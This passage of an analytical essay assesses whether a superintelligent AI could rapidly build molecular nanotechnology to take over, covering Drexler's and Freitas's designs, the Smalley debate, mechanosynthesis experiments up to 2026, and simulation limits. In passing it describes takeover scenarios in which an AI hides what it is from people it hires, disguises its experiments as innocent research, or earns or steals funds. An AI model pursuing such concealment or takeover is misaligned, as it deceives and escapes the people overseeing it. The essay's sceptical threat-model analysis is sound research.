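| Behaviour of oxygen at 1,000 atm | 1.51 billion molecules per tank | Well-tested physics |
| Strength of the walls | Working stress of 100,000 atm | Known bond strengths, assuming a crystal without flaws |
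| Pumps | A million molecules a second each | A design in *Nanosystems* |
| Power plant and computer | 0.3 picowatts; 10,000 bits a second | Designs on paper |
| Tolerance by the body | Little or no reaction | Preliminary tests on diamond-like surfaces |

Freitas calculates a hundredfold safety margin for the walls by comparing the strength of the material with the pressure of the gas. But the stress in the wall of a thin vessel is greater than the pressure of the gas inside. The 18 billion atoms he allows for the structure would make about a tenth of a cubic micron of solid diamond. Even if all of it went into the tanks, the stress in their walls would be several thousand atmospheres, so the true margin is probably closer to twenty than a hundred. That would still be comfortable if the crystal could be made flawless.

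The pumps are a bigger assumption. Freitas explains that plain pressurised tanks would be nearly useless, because a cubic centimetre of them would run out of oxygen in two minutes and they would let carbon dioxide and acid build up in the blood. A working device has to refill itself in the lungs and carry carbon dioxide back, so it needs at least a hundred pumps running at once, each built from about 100,000 atoms. Physics gives good reason to think a tiny diamond tank could hold this much gas, but whether it could do the work of a blood cell depends on parts that Freitas took from Drexler's calculations.

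Yudkowsky and Soares expect Freitas's exact design to run into trouble somewhere, as new and complicated designs nearly always do. They conclude only that some replacement could carry oxygen far better than blood does, which seems likely.

### Disputes about the physics

The best-known criticism of Drexler's physics came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He wrote in 2001, in a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". He argued that a molecular robot's fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit around a reaction, and that the atoms they carried would stick to them. The book replies that both objections concern mechanosynthesis, not self-replication.

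*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men debated the idea. Drexler opened by calling Smalley's objection about fingers a straw man. He said he had never proposed gripping single atoms. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and they would need no fingers, just as enzymes and ribosomes need none.

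Smalley agreed that a machine that worked like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said that it would need water and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said that conveyors and positioning arms would bring the molecules together, instead of relying on random motion in a liquid, and that keeping everything else out of reach would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would pick different ingredients or a different target.

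In his last letter Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction, but seldom the one you want. Drexler had not convinced him that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He also took Drexler's failure to offer a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea could not work.

Smalley did not prove that the machines are impossible. His claim about water looks weak. Six months later, Drexler wrote in a letter, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he had found no scientist willing to endorse it. The National Research Council chapter mentions a natural counterexample: the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in watery surroundings. The lack of a building plan also doesn't show that a machine could not exist. But Smalley's doubt about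 the list of reactions was fair, and general principles can't settle it. Drexler needed enough reliable reactions to build every part of his factory, and finding out whether there are enough means checking them one by one.

Drexler's designs are scaled-down versions of familiar machinery. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones argues that their supporters seriously underestimate how differently matter behaves at that size, where surfaces attract each other strongly and heat keeps everything shaking. He expects the most trouble for devices that must work in ordinary surroundings rather than in a very cold vacuum.

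A textbook formula shows how much the shaking matters. The typical distance by which heat displaces the tip of an arm is

√(kT ÷ s),

where s is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would wobble by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so such an arm could tell one position from the next. If the arm were a hundred times less stiff, it would wobble by 0.2 nanometres and would often miss.

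Drexler responds to worries about heat by pointing out that cells build molecular machines in spite of it. But cells also use the shaking that heat causes, because it brings the right molecules together until they fit. The mechanical arms in Drexler's proposed factory would have to resist the shaking, which they could do if they were stiff enough. Resisting it is more of a problem for the early tools than for the finished factory. In the exchange with Smalley, Drexler proposed starting with molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid and using them to build better ones. Such tools tend to be soft, and Jones says that nobody has made clear how to get from soft systems to stiff ones.

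Some calculated bounds have turned out to be wrong. To be cautious, Drexler assumed in *Nanosystems* that a single radiation strike would disable a molecular machine, which made the problem he had to solve harder than it might be. Freitas later calculated how quickly self-copying machines could consume the biosphere. Because of Drexler's assumption, Freitas supposed that most of each machine's weight would be shielding, and he took his answer, a little under three days, as the fastest possible.

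Yudkowsky and Soares report in a footnote that the assumption was false. Machines that can survive a strike need less shielding, so they can be lighter and might copy themselves faster than Freitas thought possible. The assumption was cautious for Drexler's question of whether the machines could work, but not for Freitas's question of how fast they could spread. Other numbers in Freitas's estimate pushed it the opposite way, so it is not a reliable minimum either. The footnote suggests that the true limit might be three hours or thirty days, a 240-fold range, but is almost surely not three years.

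This correction concerned an important input, although it does not make the machines look safer. Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* names background radiation as the main source of damage that looks hard to reduce. There was no prototype, and engineers usually discover such mistakes when a prototype behaves unexpectedly.

### From a possible machine to a takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between describing a thing and making it with a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond. The sphere is easy to describe. It would be about eight centimetres across and contain some 5 × 10^25 carbon atoms, each in a known place. No law of physics forbids it, but they concede that making one is much harder than describing it.

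Suppose somebody had an arm that could place a million atoms a second, roughly the speed that Drexler claimed in his letters. One such arm would need about 1.6 trillion years to finish the sphere. Finishing in a day would take nearly 600 trillion arms. If the arms could build more arms, one would become that many after about 49 doublings. This would take two days at the rate that Yudkowsky and Soares derive from *Nanosystems*, which is one doubling an hour. Self-copying therefore makes it easy to get enough arms, and nearly all of the difficulty lies in getting the first one that works. We learn least from the calculations about how to get that first arm, because they describe what it could do once somebody had it.

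The National Research Council committee reached a similar view of the whole field. Its review was the closest thing to the independent scientific review Drexler had requested in his letters to Smalley. The committee accepted that his arguments used established science and reported no fatal error. But it found the feasibility of his ideas hard to judge because many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. Computer models may show that a structure would be stable, it wrote, but this "does not tell one how to build it".

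One of the committee's worries was that an object with more parts is more likely to have one in the wrong place. Freitas's blood cell has 18 billion structural atoms. If the builder misplaced one atom in a billion, each cell would contain about 18 mistakes, and only about one cell in 66 million would be perfect. At one mistake in a hundred billion, 84 per cent would be perfect. Drexler replies that his machines would be as reliable as the switches in a computer and that a good design tolerates some failures. Freitas allows for failures by giving every component at least tenfold redundancy. The committee knew of such arguments but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speeds and efficiencies that real systems would reach, or which line of research would best lead to them.

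It placed Drexler's work in the tradition of Tsiolkovsky's rockets and the space elevator, a proposed cable reaching from the ground into orbit. People later built the rockets, but nobody has built the elevator. Good exploratory engineering can evidently lead to either result, and we can't tell from the calculation alone which to expect.

Defenders can fairly answer that the committee was describing what human scientists knew in 2006. Its inability to predict a result doesn't show that the result is impossible, and a superintelligence might see a path that the committee could not. But that would be a claim about the superintelligence, and Drexler's calculations contain nothing about one. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him as saying that his method explores "the timeless implications of known physical law", which he contrasts with the time-bound consequences of human actions.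 A takeover is time-bound, and the strength of diamond has no bearing on whether an agent could finish one before its opponents reacted.

Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that the physical possibility of Drexler's machines doesn't necessarily mean that early smarter-than-human systems could build anything close to them. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could, because they think the task is mostly thinking and don't expect the testing to take very long. They say their book doesn't depend on this guess, since they think humanity would lose even without such technology.

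In his first letter, Drexler reminded Smalley of his own remark that a scientist who says something is impossible is probably wrong, and one who says it is possible is probably underestimating how long it will take. Drexler was entitled to cite the remark for its point about impossibility, but anyone who uses his calculations to predict a takeover within weeks also has to address its point about underestimating time.

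## What happened when people tried to build what had been described

Drexler and his supporters predicted when his machines would be built. The early dates have passed, and nobody has built a molecular factory yet. By 1995 Drexler was giving 2015 as a rough date for molecular nanotechnology. In 1999 Yudkowsky suspected that progress had sped up since then, and he guessed "no later than 2010".

People miss dates for many reasons, so the delay alone is weak evidence about whether such a factory is feasible. The reasons for the delay are better evidence. Sceptics say that a summary of a plan leaves out the obstacles. We can't check this for most takeover routes, because nobody has tried to follow them. But researchers have tried to take the first step towards Drexler's factory, and we know quite a lot about how it went.

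### The nanofactory plan

In 2000 Robert Freitas, who designed the artificial red blood cell, and Ralph Merkle, who had worked with Drexler on molecular computers, began what became the Nanofactory Collaboration. They wanted to build a factory, perhaps small enough to sit on a desk, that would use simple gases such as propane to make products out of diamond or similarly stiff materials. By 2010 the group had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries.

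Their plan called for four abilities. The first was diamond mechanosynthesis, which meant using a tool to add or remove a few atoms at a time on a diamond workpiece. The second was programmable assembly, which meant fitting the finished parts together into gears, motors and arms. The third was parallel assembly, which meant running millions of production lines at once, because a single line would be far too slow. The fourth was designing all this on a computer and testing it in simulation. The group's timetable had the first three working by 2023 and companies selling nanofactories by 2030.

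The projection assumed ideal funding, which the group put at $1 million to $5 million a year. The group estimated that participants contributed time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. That is less than $4 million over the decade, so lack of money is part of the reason the group missed its dates.

Most of the work was theoretical. In *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part II* (2004), Mann and colleagues simulated a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Such a tool has to hold the carbon with chemical bonds rather than a mechanical grip, let the carbon bond to the diamond, and then pull away to break its own bonds with the carbon.

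The first half looked easy because the carbon released about 3 electronvolts (a unit of energy convenient for single bonds) as it bonded to the diamond. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, which a mechanical pull could supply. But the pull could break the carbon's bonds to either the tool or the diamond, and breaking its bonds to the diamond took less energy. In the simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed to leave the carbon behind four times in five, and one with silicon atoms failed every time. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium tool worked every time. The two results for the germanium tool differ so much that someone has to test it physically.

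Mann and colleagues also found that the tools would interfere with each other. Two loaded tools that met face to face would tend to fuse and become useless, and a tool that touched another's side would tear off a hydrogen atom and spoil its own load. This would be manageable for an experimenter with one tool, but a factory with millions of tools packed closely together would have to keep them from touching.

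In 2007 the Collaboration finished a three-year study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools, which together were supposed to be enough to make diamond, carbon nanotubes and the tools themselves. The group had also calculated which unwanted side reactions might occur. The study was far more detailed than Yudkowsky's one-sentence route to a molecular factory, but the Collaboration dates the first comprehensive description of an experimental path to a working nanofactory to 2025, a quarter of a century after its work began.

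### Ten months with diamond

One experimental group joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who had started out as a critic. In a 2004 debate with a supporter of molecular manufacturing, he called even the basic carbon-placing reaction nearly impossible in practice and asked how anyone would get one tool to find another. He said he had lost count of the experiments that ended when a molecule stuck to the microscope's tip instead of moving where he pushed it. Freitas corresponded with him and persuaded him to test the idea. Britain's research council for engineering and physical sciences supported the experiments, which had a budget of about $3 million and were planned to run for five years from October 2008.

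Moriarty's group spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. They used an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip, and they needed to see single atoms to tell whether a reaction had worked. Nobody had published an image from this kind of microscope that showed single atoms on diamond until another group did in 2010.

He later explained why diamond was so difficult. The end of a tip often loses its shape during an experiment. On silicon, the experimenter can usually restore it with a pulse of voltage or a gentle push into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back, which is slow. Silicon is also far easier to prepare than diamond, because heating it to about 1,200 °C and letting it cool leaves large flat areas. After about a year the group moved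 to silicon and did much better, although they made a tiny mechanical switch there and not a deposit of carbon.

The simulations had revealed the chemical problems, such as tools that fuse or take their load back. They had not shown that experimenters would be unable to see the workpiece or keep the tip in shape, since a simulated surface is clean and its atoms are always visible. The written plan therefore didn't include the obstacles that stopped the first attempt. But Moriarty had described several of the practical difficulties four years before he began, because he worked with such tips every day. Much of what he knew came from failed experiments, which laboratories seldom publish.

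### Carbon on silicon in 2026

Research on diamond mechanosynthesis continued inside a company, CBN Nano Technologies of Ottawa, although by 2023 it looked dead because hardly anything on it had appeared in journals for ten years. *Improved Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*, by Freitas, Merkle and colleagues, describes inventions that belong to the company, which now holds a Canadian patent on them. The Canadian government and a banknote printer, the Canadian Bank Note Company, have paid for experiments there.

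The company's main advance was a way to avoid relying on a microscope tip whose atomic structure is uncertain. A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the tiny current between them, which reveals the atoms. The tip can also move atoms, but experimenters rarely know exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the arrangement. Their moving probe has a flat silicon end, and tall molecules fixed to the surface below serve as the tips. Chemists make these molecules to a known design, so any that land upright have the same structure. Each one can produce an image of the probe and then react with it. When the probe gets dirty, the experimenters heat it to 1,200 °C, much as Moriarty had described for silicon, and they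 can do this at least a dozen times.

The company's researchers used this arrangement to remove single hydrogen atoms from the probe. Then, in May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed pairs of carbon atoms where they wanted them. They formed an X from nine pairs and made four-atom chains by adding a second pair to some of those already placed. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, where it was much less reliable.

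| Operation | Surface | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 27 of 28 (96%) | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place another pair beside it | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
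| Extend the other pair | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | Bare silicon | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

Small changes to the surface or the tool had large effects. The tool placed carbon 54 per cent of the time on bare silicon, where it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. On silicon coated with hydrogen, after the experimenters had removed two hydrogen atoms at the target, it placed carbon 93 per cent of the time. To make a tool that would only remove silicon, Blue and colleagues then replaced one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon and shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool never left carbon behind in 163 attempts, which is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent.

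Bond strengths would have been a poor guide to these results. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond between the carbon and the tool takes 5.200 electronvolts to break, and the new bond between the carbon and the silicon takes 5.139. If anything, the new bond should break first and the carbon should leave with the tool. In practice, the carbon nearly always stayed on the silicon. A fuller simulation of the whole movement did reproduce this, but the experimenters needed their own trials to know which calculation to trust.

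These results are an advance on 2023, when it was fair to say that nobody had deposited carbon this way. They also support Drexler in his dispute with Smalley. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary by supporters of preserving people at low temperature for later revival, argues that Smalley's worries about fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems. That seems right for the few reactions in the table. Smalley also doubted that there would ever be many reliable reactions, and there are still few.

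The Collaboration's first goal was to place atoms on diamond, but these atoms are on silicon. The carbon work took place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin (−269 °C). Each tool molecule works only once, and the longest carbon chain has four atoms. Future Timeline (2026) notes that the carbon paper had not yet been peer-reviewed, and Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) says the work falls short of a molecular assembler. All three sets of results come from one company, with Freitas and Merkle among the authors, so an independent laboratory still needs to repeat them.

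The success rates are also too low for building anything large. If the four carbon steps on hydrogen-coated silicon succeed or fail independently, the full eight-atom pattern comes out right about 70 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent per step, a run of 100 steps would be free of mistakes about once in 1,400 attempts. A mistake need not ruin the job, because the experimenters can look at the result after each step, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom left by one of their operations. But checking and repairing take time. Even without mistakes, a single tool placing one pair of atoms a minute would need about 17,000 years to build Freitas's artificial blood cell, which has 18 billion structural atoms. The Collaboration's plan included millions of parallel lines for this reason, but nobody has started on them.

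AI has begun to take over some of the tedious work. In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* reported on a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules with a microscope tip. According to Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula*, it arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules into a honeycomb on copper, in about 900 operations over more than 25 hours. It learned from its own attempts how best to push the molecules. It slid whole molecules across a surface and did not build new ones. The tip still sometimes becomes unstable, and a human operator then has to repair it.

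### Factories, materials and practice

Critics say that takeover scenarios all treat research as if it were mostly thinking, and leave out precision factories, special materials, long rounds of testing, experimental data and skill learned only by doing the work. They point to the time and money that advanced hardware takes now. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and a new chip takes years to get from design to manufacture. They conclude that even a very capable AI would need years to design and build a nanofactory, and that secrecy would make it even harder.

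These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because such programmes also wait for budgets, contracts and political decisions. In 1940 North American Aviation finished the first airframe of the P-51 Mustang about four months after it received the order, so long lead times are evidently not inevitable. But the company already had a factory, suppliers and experienced aircraft workers, which are what the critics say the scenarios leave out.

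Defenders reply that a superintelligence could work much faster than people do. They compare it to speedrunners, who try to finish a video game as fast as possible and easily beat good ordinary players, even without exploiting bugs. Engineers likewise build a familiar machine much faster than the first of its kind. But the comparison with games supports the critics more than the defenders, because a speedrunner learned her speed by playing the same levels over and over, in a game that behaves the same way every time. A superintelligence building the first molecular factory would be doing something nobody had done before. It might need far less practice than we would, but the analogy gives no reason to think so.

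Defenders also reply that someone in 1600 who judged by the abilities of the engineers of the day could have dismissed cars, flying machines and moving pictures, all of which were eventually built. Critics answer that anyone who said in 1600 that flying machines were at least a century away would have been right. The defenders have a point, since research has sped up enormously since 1600 and could speed up again. But they still need a reason to expect this particular machine within a few years, and the history of flight doesn't provide one.

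The two sides may disagree less about timing than they seem to. One defender expected the step from roughly human-level AI to swarms of tiny machines to take between a day and five years, and five years would allow a lot of laboratory work. But he was thinking of a million superintelligences working in the open, served by an obedient nation. Yudkowsky's route starts with a single system that has to hide what it is from the person it hires. If superintelligences already command a nation, they have much of the power that the molecular factory was supposed to give them.

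### Descriptions that came true

Engineers have built other machines that were first described on paper. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that could carry out any calculation if someone gave it the right instructions. In 1948 engineers in Manchester ran the first program stored in an electronic computer's own memory. Turing's argument about what such machines can do has held up, but it did not cover how to build a fast memory. The engineers solved that problem by storing digits as spots of electric charge on a tube like the one in an old television.

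In the late 1840s the mathematician Charles Babbage drew up detailed plans for a mechanical calculator, Difference Engine No. 2, but nobody built it in his lifetime. The Science Museum in London completed the calculating part in 1991 and it worked, although its builders had to correct some mistakes in the drawings. The design was essentially sound, even though it would have looked like a failure for more than 140 years.

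In his 1959 talk, Feynman set up a small test of whether people could build what he described. He also calculated that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin if its pages were shrunk 25,000 times in each direction, with each dot of the printing still about 32 atoms across. He offered $1,000 to the first person to write a page of a book at that scale, and another $1,000 for a working electric motor that would fit into a cube one sixty-fourth of an inch wide.

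William McLellan, an engineer, won the motor prize within a year, using tweezers and a microscope. Nobody won the page prize until 1985, when Tom Newman, a Stanford student, wrote the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* with an electron beam. Feynman was right that physics allowed both, but his figures did not indicate that one would take less than a year and the other about 26 years.

Feynman also suggested a way to make very small machines. An operator would control a pair of mechanical hands, which would build a smaller pair, which would build a smaller pair still. Engineers did reach tiny scales, but mainly by printing circuits onto silicon with light. This supports Yudkowsky's view that someone who finds one path blocked may find another. But the engineers' success is no evidence for the method Feynman described, and the method that worked took a whole industry several decades.

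### How often such plans work

We can't estimate how often promising plans succeed from a few famous cases. Medicine has much better records, because every drug that enters human trials either wins approval or doesn't. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, examined drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021). About 52 per cent of candidates passed the first stage of trials, which mostly tests safety. Of those, 29 per cent passed the second, which looks for signs that the drug works in patients. Then 58 per cent passed the large trials of the third stage, and regulators approved 91 per cent of those that passed. Multiplying these rates gives an overall approval rate of about 8 per cent.

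Chemists had already made each of those candidates, biologists had usually tested it in animals, and a company had thought it worth a great deal of money. A takeover outline has passed none of these tests. This doesn't mean that its chance of success is 8 per cent or less, because drugs can also fail for being unsafe, which wouldn't count against a takeover plan. But the figures do show that well-informed people with money at stake often back plans that fail when tried, and that the plans fail most often at the first test of whether they work.

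Outside medicine, any list of successes and failures depends on who made it. People remember Turing's machine because it worked, while most failed proposals left almost no record. If inventors describe 1,000 machines and build 50, and historians remember all 50 successes but only the 50 most colourful failures, their readers will think that half of such ideas work, when only one in twenty does.

Other distortions make success look rarer than it is. A machine that is late counts as a failure until somebody builds it, as Babbage's calculator did. Companies can keep good results quiet for years, which is partly why mechanosynthesis looked dead in 2023. Some plans fail only because nobody funds a serious attempt, and ideas that prove easy soon become ordinary products that nobody thinks of as visions. The drug figures are skewed in both directions. Companies raise the success rate by putting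 only their better candidates into trials, but they lower it by dropping some drugs for commercial reasons.

Writers choose a takeover route because it is vivid or easy to explain, while a superintelligence would choose one because it was likely to work. Published outlines could therefore fail more often than the plans a superintelligence would try.

### Human delays and machine delays

All of this evidence is about people. It strongly supports the claim that when humans describe a new kind of machine, they usually leave out problems that take years to solve, and that careful calculation doesn't reveal most of these problems. It would be a mistake to assume that a superintelligence would take just as long, because a better mind would remove some of the reasons people are slow, though not all of them.

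Damian Allis, a chemist at CBN Nano Technologies and a co-author of the carbon paper, said on social media that he had worked on the theory for over 22 years, according to Future Timeline. Some of that time was probably spent waiting for a good idea. Swapping the two sides of the microscope needed no new physics, and a cleverer designer might have thought of it much earlier, or might have started with silicon and avoided the ten months lost on diamond. Some of the time was spent waiting for money, which a capable machine might earn or steal.

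The rest of the delay came from equipment and trials. The paper that introduced the reversed microscope has 60 authors. They had to make new molecules, etch and clean the probes, cool everything to 4 kelvin and carry out hundreds of reactions, some of which went differently than the bond strengths suggested. Nobody has worked out how the years divide between thinking and doing. An agent that could skip all the thinking would still need a laboratory like this one, and people to run it, to build the technology that was supposed to make it independent of people.

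## Whether thought and data can replace experiments

A superintelligence might not need such a laboratory for long. Experimenters discovered many of the obstacles to molecular machines through experiments, but a much better thinker might have predicted them. People who find Yudkowsky's route believable mostly expect thinking to replace most of the trials. Their critics reply that nobody has yet recorded some of the necessary facts, so even a superintelligence would need experiments to discover them.

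### The one-shot dispute

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, makes the critics' case that nobody could design a new, non-biological kind of self-copying molecular machine from present knowledge and have it work straight away. The post doesn't deny that such machines could exist, or that an AI might build them eventually. But the AI would need high-quality laboratories to run carefully specified experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed. For now, only leading laboratories run by people could do this, which gives those people a chance to delay the AI by years.

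Engineers sometimes get a complicated machine right the first time. An experienced designer can draw a new circuit board and send it to a factory, and it will have a good chance of working. The post's author explains that the chips on the board are already extremely predictable when used as specified. Designers of molecular machines don't have a catalogue of tested parts like these chips.

The author thinks the AI would gain little in the short run by hiding its experiments inside innocent-looking research, because unrelated experiments reveal hardly anything about the particular molecules it needs. The AI might also start from living cells, which already copy themselves, but it would then have to make them communicate and run software, which the author considers another enormous research project.

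Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this reasoning would have led people in 2008 to conclude that even a superintelligence couldn't solve protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which heavily influences what the protein does. At the time, he considered predicting protein structure the hardest or least likely step of his route, and he had claimed only that a superintelligence could choose special proteins that fold predictably. AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, later did well on natural proteins in general.

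This example is a good answer to anyone who argues that a problem is too hard for any machine to solve. But the post's author argued that a machine needs data, so the example helps Yudkowsky only if AlphaFold 2 succeeded with little data.

### What AlphaFold 2 had to work with

Every two years, the organisers of the CASP competition give research groups the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. The groups predict the structures, and the organisers compare the predictions with the measurements. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly reflects how much of the protein a group has put in the right place. Researchers informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all the proteins and 87.0 in the hardest category, where no similar known structure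 could guide the prediction.

DeepMind had trained the program on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971. Measuring a structure can take months or years. If each had taken one person only three months, the archive would represent more than 42,000 years of work.

The program also used evolutionary data. It compared each new protein with related sequences from other organisms, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they are often close together in the folded shape. The sequences come from organisms that survived, so they contain information about which variants worked.

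AlphaFold 2 therefore made many future experiments unnecessary by using data from past ones. This fits the critics' view better than Yudkowsky suggests in his reply. Researchers have no comparable archive of mechanosynthesis experiments. The silicon trials described earlier consist of 739 attempts at seven operations, and most of those attempts are only months old.

But a better learner might need much less data. Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) built OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, and retrained it on much smaller and less varied sets of protein structures. It still predicted the structures of new proteins surprisingly well, although it could use the sequences of related proteins.

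Yudkowsky's narrower claim about special proteins also has some support from before 2008. In 2003, Kuhlman and colleagues reported designing Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. Its measured structure matched the design to within about the length of a chemical bond. A designer can choose an easy case, which someone studying natural proteins can't do. Sceptics who thought in 2008 that a superintelligence couldn't design even specially chosen proteins had overlooked this result. But the Top7 team's software also used fragments of protein structures that had been measured experimentally.

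Commenters under the 2023 post point out that AlphaFold 2 still makes errors, especially in long loops, and marks some regions as low-confidence. It usually predicts a single static shape, but a machine has moving parts. The post's author adds that a protein's shape doesn't fully explain its function.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether newer programs, including AlphaFold 3, had learned the physics of how proteins hold smaller molecules. They altered the pocket in a protein so that a small molecule should no longer fit or stick there. The programs often put the molecule in the pocket anyway. The programs seem to have relied on resemblance to known cases, which is a poor basis for predictions about a machine unlike any of them.

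### Why nobody simulates everything exactly

An AI without an archive could try to calculate the answer from physics. The post's author accepts that a perfect simulation could in theory replace the experiments, because physicists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons well enough. The amount of computing required makes such a simulation difficult.

Electrons repel each other, so a program can't work out where each one is likely to be and then add up the results. It has to consider every combination of positions. If it allows K positions along each of three directions for N electrons, it needs

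K^(3N)

numbers just to describe their state. With ten positions in each direction, every extra electron multiplies the total by a thousand. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Describing those takes 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Scientists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, replaces the list of combinations with the density of electrons at each point. In a simple version, the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of electrons. With GW, a more accurate method, it grows with the fourth power. Suppose a supercomputer needs one minute for 100 electrons with the simple method and 100 minutes with GW. Larger systems would then take the following times.

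| Electrons | Simple method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Even the slow method, GW, has errors. Van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev (2006) compared calculated and measured band gaps. A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it helps determine the colour of an LED. The simplest method was often wrong by a factor of two or more. The best version of GW was far closer, but was still off by about 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

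Small errors in energy can make large differences to a chemical reaction. If a calculation gets the height of an energy barrier wrong by an amount E, it gets the speed of the reaction wrong by a factor of about

exp(E ÷ kT),

where k and T mean the same as in the formula for gas pressure. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted speed almost fiftyfold, and an error of 0.2 changes it more than two thousandfold. In the carbon experiments on silicon, the two bonds that competed for the carbon differed by only 0.061 electronvolts. Errors larger than that are common in density functional calculations.

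A person who runs a molecular nanotechnology company said in a forum discussion that the company's simulations of mechanosynthesis take days or weeks and that laboratory results seldom match them. The simulations' uncertainty is often larger than the energy differences that decide the outcome. The commenter expects the first machines to take years of laboratory work, whether people or an AI does it, even though accurate simulations would benefit the company.

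The same commenter explains why exact simulation couldn't have done what AlphaFold 2 did. The most detailed simulations advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond would take a trillion steps, each requiring a lot of computation. DeepMind avoided this by using the archive of measured structures. A program that learned about molecular machines from today's calculations would copy their errors, and without measurements nobody could tell how large they were.

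Others in the discussion thought that this proved too little, because worst cases don't matter much to an engineer who can avoid them. Predicting how any protein chain will fold is also computationally intractable in the worst case, yet AlphaFold 2 does well on the proteins that people care about. The company's founder at one point said it was provable that no faster method could cover all the relevant cases accurately. When someone asked for the proof, the founder offered only examples of existing methods failing, which show that chemists lack a good shortcut but not that none exists.

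Yudkowsky's own position has a similar gap. When asked whether his superintelligence would run simulations or design its proteins by pure thought, he replied that at that level the two hardly differ, and "You just compute each thing you need to know efficiently." That assumes an efficient method exists for each thing. Another commenter gave Bitcoin mining as a counterexample, since miners know no better method than trying one number after another.

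### Designing around ignorance

An engineer can build a reliable machine without predicting everything inside it. One of Yudkowsky's defenders quotes *Radical Abundance*, a later book by Drexler, on this point. Nobody can predict the swirls in turbulent water flowing through a pipe, but the tap still delivers water because the pipe confines the swirls. Aircraft wings stay on because designers allow for flaws in the metal and errors in their calculations.

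Engineers can also confine the hardest calculations to a few basic parts. The designer of a transistor has to calculate how charge moves through silicon, but the designer of a circuit can treat the transistor as a component with known behaviour. A superintelligence might likewise need detailed simulations only for a small set of molecular parts. The company's founder partly agrees. In the founder's view, if the parts are rigid, large and slow enough, designers can use mechanical models that need little computation, and AI could help them a great deal. But the founder has doubts about the chemistry that would produce the first such parts.

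These methods reduce the need for experiments, but they depend on earlier ones. Drexler points out that engineers look up the strength of a particular grade of steel in a table rather than calculating it. The table exists because somebody pulled samples until they broke. Choosing a safety margin also requires some idea of how wrong the design might be, which is one of the unknowns for a new kind of machine.

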